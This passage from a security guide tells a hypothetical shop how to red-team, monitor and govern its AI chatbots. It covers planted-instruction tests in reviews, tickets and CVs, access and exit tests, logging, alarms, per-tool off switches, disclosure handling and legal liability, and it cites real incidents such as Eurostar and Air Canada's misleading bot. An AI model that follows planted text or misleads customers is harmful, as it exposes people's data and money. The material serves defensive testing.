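For the public chat, Pellow's should choose a recent model with published injection results, mark any text written by outsiders, and keep the tool instructions short and strict. The code in the refund tool already rejects late and repeated claims, so a filter on the chat would mostly catch attempts that would have failed anyway. Pellow's would do better to spend the money on filters for the assistant that summarises tickets for staff. That assistant processes text from anyone who fills in the contact form, and a false alarm would take an employee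 about a minute to handle instead of driving away a customer. Pellow's should put an input filter on the tickets and a tool-call filter on any email the assistant drafts.

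## Testing the system, watching it and responding to reports

Model makers measure the attack rates they publish in their own test scenarios, with different tools and documents from those an operator's chatbot uses. An operator therefore has to test its own chatbot before launch, monitor it afterwards, and have someone ready to act when an outsider reports a flaw.

### A test in four stages

Pellow's starts with the access checks because they are the easiest to test. Code that doesn't check whether an order belongs to the logged-in customer never does, so one request for another customer's order exposes the fault. Measuring how easily customers can manipulate the model is also of little use while any customer can open any order by asking for it.

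The tester works on a copy of the system with the same software and settings but invented customer records, because a successful attack on the live bot would pay out real money.

| Stage | What the tester does | What counts as a failure | What to record as a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access checks | Calls every tool with one customer's login and another customer's records | Any data or any change, even once | Nothing, because every success is a failure |
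| 2. Direct attempts | Asks, as a customer, for things the rules forbid | The shop pays, a record changes against the rules, or the bot makes a promise that an honest customer could rely on | The model requests a forbidden action and the tool's code refuses it |
| 3. Planted text | Puts a harmless instruction in every source the bots read | Text from an excluded source reaches the model, or planted text leads to a tool call | The model follows the instruction only in the wording of its reply |
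| 4. Exits | Replaces the model with a script that requests the worst action each tool might allow | Data reaches the tester's own mailbox or server, or a cap gives way | Nothing, because every success is a failure |

In the first stage, the tester repeats the two-account test for every tool, both through the chat and by calling the tool's code directly. The tester also sends back an altered conversation history to see whether the server accepts it, as Eurostar's did.

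In the second stage, the tester invents at least one false story for each rule in the shop's written policy, then reads the tool log as well as the replies. If the model requested a refund on day 90 and the code refused it, Tom got no money, but only one of the two barriers worked. The tester therefore counts refused requests to measure how well the model resists false stories, and paid refunds to measure how well the whole system does.

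Testers disagree about when a weakness counts as a vulnerability. mldangelo would reserve the word for findings that cross a security boundary and cause demonstrated harm, such as reading another user's chats, issuing a refund without authority, or running code in another person's session. By that standard a leaked system prompt is not a vulnerability, and Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its own consumer apps. The standard is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, but Pellow's should still keep the list of weaknesses, because a weakness in a bot that can only talk could do more harm if the bot later gets a refund tool.

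In the third stage, the tester plants an instruction in a product page, a review, a delivery note, a ticket, an email and a CV, once in plain view and once in hidden text in each. The instruction can be mild, such as a request to mention an invented lamp colour.

In the fourth stage, a script replaces the model, so the result doesn't depend on whether a test prompt happens to trick it. The script behaves like a model that an attacker fully controls. It tries to email an order to an outside address, adds a picture from an unknown website to a reply, and sends 50 refund requests at once. If the limits hold against the script, they will also hold when the real model makes the same requests, whatever wording the attacker used.

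The vendor's programmers should automate both the exit tests and the access checks, since both give yes-or-no answers. Support staff are good at the direct attempts because they have heard the stories customers tell. Someone who didn't build the system should run the whole plan before launch and then once a year. The contract with an outside tester should specify two accounts at every level of access. Pellow's should also give the tester the system prompt, the list of tools and the logs. Otherwise the tester will spend paid days finding out what a patient attacker would learn anyway.

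### What a clean result is worth

The direct attempts and the planted text involve chance, because a model may refuse the same story nine times and accept it the tenth. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. If all n attempts fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below that value.

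| Attempts, all of which failed | Upper limit on the true rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Pellow's expects 100 hostile chats a day. A bot that withstood all 300 test attempts could still fail in up to about 1% of hostile chats (the 95% upper confidence limit), and at that rate it would pay a fraudster on 63% of days. If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the upper limit would be about 1.6%.

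This holds only if the attempts are independent. Trying 30 stories ten times each gives 300 attempts but samples only 30 stories. If the model's answer depends mostly on the story, the result is closer to the first row of the table than to the third.

Real attackers also do more damage than the formula suggests, because they learn. They reword a request after each refusal, so their odds improve as they go. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used this method to break most of the defences they tested. At 1% per attempt, the first success takes 100 attempts on average, but once an attacker finds a story that works, it may work almost every time, including for anyone who reads it online. A clean test gives some idea of how long the first success will take, but not of the loss afterwards, which depends on the caps and on how soon somebody notices.

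Testers should adapt their attacks after each failure, as real attackers do, even though attackers can't see the logs and risk being detected each time they fail. An external tester might get three days, read the logs after each failure, and report how many attempts the first success took and how often the same text worked when repeated.

### When to test again

A passed test describes one version of the system.

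| What changed | Stages to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, including any backup model that answers when the usual one is busy | Direct attempts and planted text |
| The system prompt or a tool's description | Direct attempts and planted text |
| A new tool, or wider powers for an old one | All four |
| A new source of documents or messages | Planted text and exits |
| The login method, staff roles or the vendor's software | Access checks and exits |

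Even a change meant to tighten security needs a new test, because stricter prompts sometimes made a model misuse its tool more often in the plugin experiments. Pellow's should require its vendor to name the exact model version in use and to announce any change in advance. Pellow's should also repeat its tests with direct attempts and planted text every few months, even when nothing has changed, because attackers' methods improve.

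Small differences between versions are hard to detect. To distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 2% reasonably reliably, a tester needs about 600 attempts on each version. If an attempt takes six messages of 3,000 tokens each, 600 attempts use 10.8 million input tokens, which cost $86 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2. A small shop can afford a test of that size if software judges the results by checking the database.

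### What to log

A log has to let an investigator reconstruct what the model received and what the software did next. The chat transcript can't do this, because a planted review never appears in it, and most of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined didn't show owners the retrieved text. For each request to the model, Pellow's should record:

- the full text sent to the model, with the role label on each piece;
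- the retrieved passages and the document each came from;
- every tool call with its arguments, its result, and whether the code allowed it;
- the account in the login session and, separately, the account that the tool acted on;
- the versions of the model, the system prompt and the tools.

The two account entries should always match in the customer chat, so a mismatch is direct evidence of a missing check. A similar search for reset links sent to an address other than the one on file would probably have exposed the fault in Meta's recovery tool on its first day.

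Storage is cheap. Three thousand tokens are about 12 kilobytes of English text, so 60,000 requests a day produce about 720 megabytes, or 65 gigabytes in 90 days. The main drawback is the risk to customers' privacy. Unlike the transcript, the full text includes the order records and addresses that the tools returned, and a thief would find it all in one place.

Pellow's already plans to keep a security log, without any words from the chats, for two years. It could keep the full text of the chats for 90 days. Meta took 44 days to discover the abuse of its tool, so a 30-day limit would have erased the text of the first two weeks. When a complaint or an alarm concerns a chat, staff can exempt that chat from deletion. Few people should have access to the full text, and the system should record each time someone opens it. The screen that displays the text must escape web code, which Lenovo's staff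 screen did not do. An AI assistant that searches the text will read whatever attackers wrote there, so it should have no tools that change anything or send messages.

### Which patterns should raise an alarm

Willing summarises Donald's advice to watch for unusual patterns in a chatbot's logs. At Pellow's these would include:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| A tool acts on an account other than the one in the session | A missing access check | Switch the tool off |
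| The code refuses three requests for other people's records in one chat | Someone is trying out record numbers | Remove the account tools from that chat |
| The same new email address or payment card appears on several accounts | Account takeovers or repeated fraud | Hold the changes and refunds for staff |
| A reply contains a link or picture that the shop's code didn't write | The model has followed planted text | Show it as plain text and save the chat |
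| Refunds or email changes rise far above normal | A flaw or a story that has spread | Call the person on duty |
| Anyone requests a decoy record | Someone is working through the records | Block the session and call the person on duty |

A decoy is an order record for an invented customer, so honest customers have no reason to request it. If every hundredth order number is a decoy, someone who tries the numbers in sequence will request one within 100 attempts.

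Pellow's has to choose an alarm threshold for the rising counts. Customers normally make about 20 email changes a day through the bot. If they do so independently of one another, chance alone will produce 30 or more changes on about one day in 46, and 35 or more on about one day in 670. An alarm at 35 would rarely sound by chance, and it would sound well before the count reaches 60, when the server starts to hold changes. Real traffic is more uneven than this calculation assumes, so Pellow's should check the threshold against a few months of its own records.

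### An off switch for each tool

The person on duty when an alarm sounds at night shouldn't have to choose between leaving a flaw open and shutting down the whole chatbot. A separate switch for each tool lets them stop refunds while the chatbot keeps answering product questions.

The switch has to remove the tool from the list the server sends to the model, so the bot stops offering it. It also has to make the tool's own code refuse every call, including calls already in the queue. Hiding a button or telling the model in the system prompt not to use the tool isn't enough.

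Each switch also needs a fallback for honest customers. Refund requests can go to staff, order lookups can move to the account page, and email changes can wait until morning. Pellow's own staff must be able to use the switches without calling the vendor. One person should be able to turn a tool off, but turning it back on should take two people and a passed test. An attacker might trigger an automatic switch on purpose to annoy other customers, but that risk is acceptable for refunds and email changes.

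### How Eurostar handled a report

Outsiders often find a flaw before the operator's alarms detect it. On 11 June 2025, Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners emailed Eurostar about flaws in its chatbot, using the address in its published disclosure policy. City AM reported that Eurostar acknowledged neither the email nor the reminder he sent a week later. The researchers reached Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn on 7 July, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. They were told to use the disclosure programme, which they had already done.

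Eurostar then said it had no record of the report. It had outsourced the programme after Donald's first email and opened a new page with a form. Donald wondered how many other reports had been lost in the change.

During these exchanges, a Eurostar security executive suggested that further attempts to draw attention to the flaws could look like blackmail, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). Donald objected that blackmail requires a threat and that nobody had made one. This account comes mostly from Pen Test Partners, but Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the original email, which supports the central complaint. Eurostar told City AM that it had promptly addressed any issues found in early testing. It also said that it reviews all reports carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the overlooked email.

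It is also unclear whether the repair was complete. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing its findings on 22 December, but that Donald did not know whether Eurostar had "fully fixed every issue". Both can be true, because researchers can see that their own attacks no longer work but can't inspect the server.

The delay probably did little harm, since the bot had no access to customers' accounts. At Cline, however, an attacker exploited the flaw that Adnan Khan had reported.

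### What a reporting channel needs

It matters most that a security report reaches someone who can act on it. Eurostar lost the report despite having a published policy, while Paradox, which had no published security contact, disabled the guessable McHire password within two hours of hearing about it.

Pellow's should publish an email address for security reports on its contact page and in security.txt, a file that researchers look for on websites. Two named people should read that mailbox, and one should answer each report within a working day with a case number. Both must be able to use the off switches. If the shop moves the service to an outside company, the old address should keep forwarding mail for at least a year, and the open cases should move too. Support staff and the bot need instructions on where to send reports that arrive through the chat or social media.

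A short policy should allow researchers to test with accounts they own and ask them to stop as soon as they see someone else's data. It should also promise that the shop won't take legal action against anyone who follows these rules. Extortion does happen, so staff should treat a demand for money in return for silence as a threat, but not a reminder about an unanswered email or a plan to publish after a reasonable time. After the repair, the shop should tell the researcher what it changed, invite a second test and agree on a date for publication.

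The reporting channel also needs testing. A colleague can send a made-up report every few months and after every change of supplier. The test fails if no person replies within one working day. Such a test would have caught Eurostar's fault in June.

### Notifying authorities and customers

The usual data breach rules apply to leaks through a chatbot. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the operator must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the operator must tell them too. Britain's version has the same time limit. The vendor must tell the operator about a breach without undue delay, so the contract should name a contact and set a deadline in hours. In the United States, state laws set the rules, and Meta had to write to state attorneys general.

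A researcher's email that includes another customer's record probably starts the 72-hour notification period, so an operator that overlooks the email may also miss the deadline. How precisely the operator can describe the breach depends on its logs. Without them, it may have to assume that a stranger saw everything they could have accessed.

The European Commission has proposed extending the limit from 72 to 96 hours and requiring operators to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, as the law firm Arendt explains in *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*. The change was still a proposal in June 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. Operators should plan for 72 hours until the change becomes law.

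### Liability for what the chatbot tells customers

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The bot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused. An airline employee later admitted that the bot had used "misleading words".

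In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance by the customer, and a loss. The airline argued that it couldn't be liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

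The ruling has limits, and Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. Air Canada also failed to supply the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal never had to decide whether suitable terms would have protected it. The man with the $1 Tahoe offer would probably be unable to show that he reasonably relied on it.

An honest customer at Pellow's who acts on a wrong answer about returns is in much the same position as Moffatt, so the shop's code should display the returns policy word for word whenever a customer asks about it. If staff discover a wrong answer, they can search the saved chats for everyone else who received it. They can also check screenshots against the saved chats to detect forgeries.

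### EU rules for recruitment bots

The EU's AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, but not a shop's support bot. Article 15, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, these systems must also have measures against inputs designed to make the model err, which probably include CVs with hidden instructions.

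These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment published that July moved the date for recruitment tools to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies needed to assess compliance. Recruitment systems on the market by the new date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is uncertain whether putting a new language model in an old hiring bot would count as a significant change.

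If Pellow's recruits in the EU with a system that the rules cover, the vendor will have to state the level of cybersecurity it tested the bot for and give people a way to stop it safely. Whoever controls the bot's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. After a serious incident, Pellow's must immediately tell the vendor and then the authorities. The vendor must file its own report within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious kinds of incident.

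Many operators put their own name on a rented bot. Under the Act, a company that puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market takes on the vendor's duties, though a contract can allocate them differently. Pellow's should agree with its vendor on who holds these duties before it rebrands the hiring bot.
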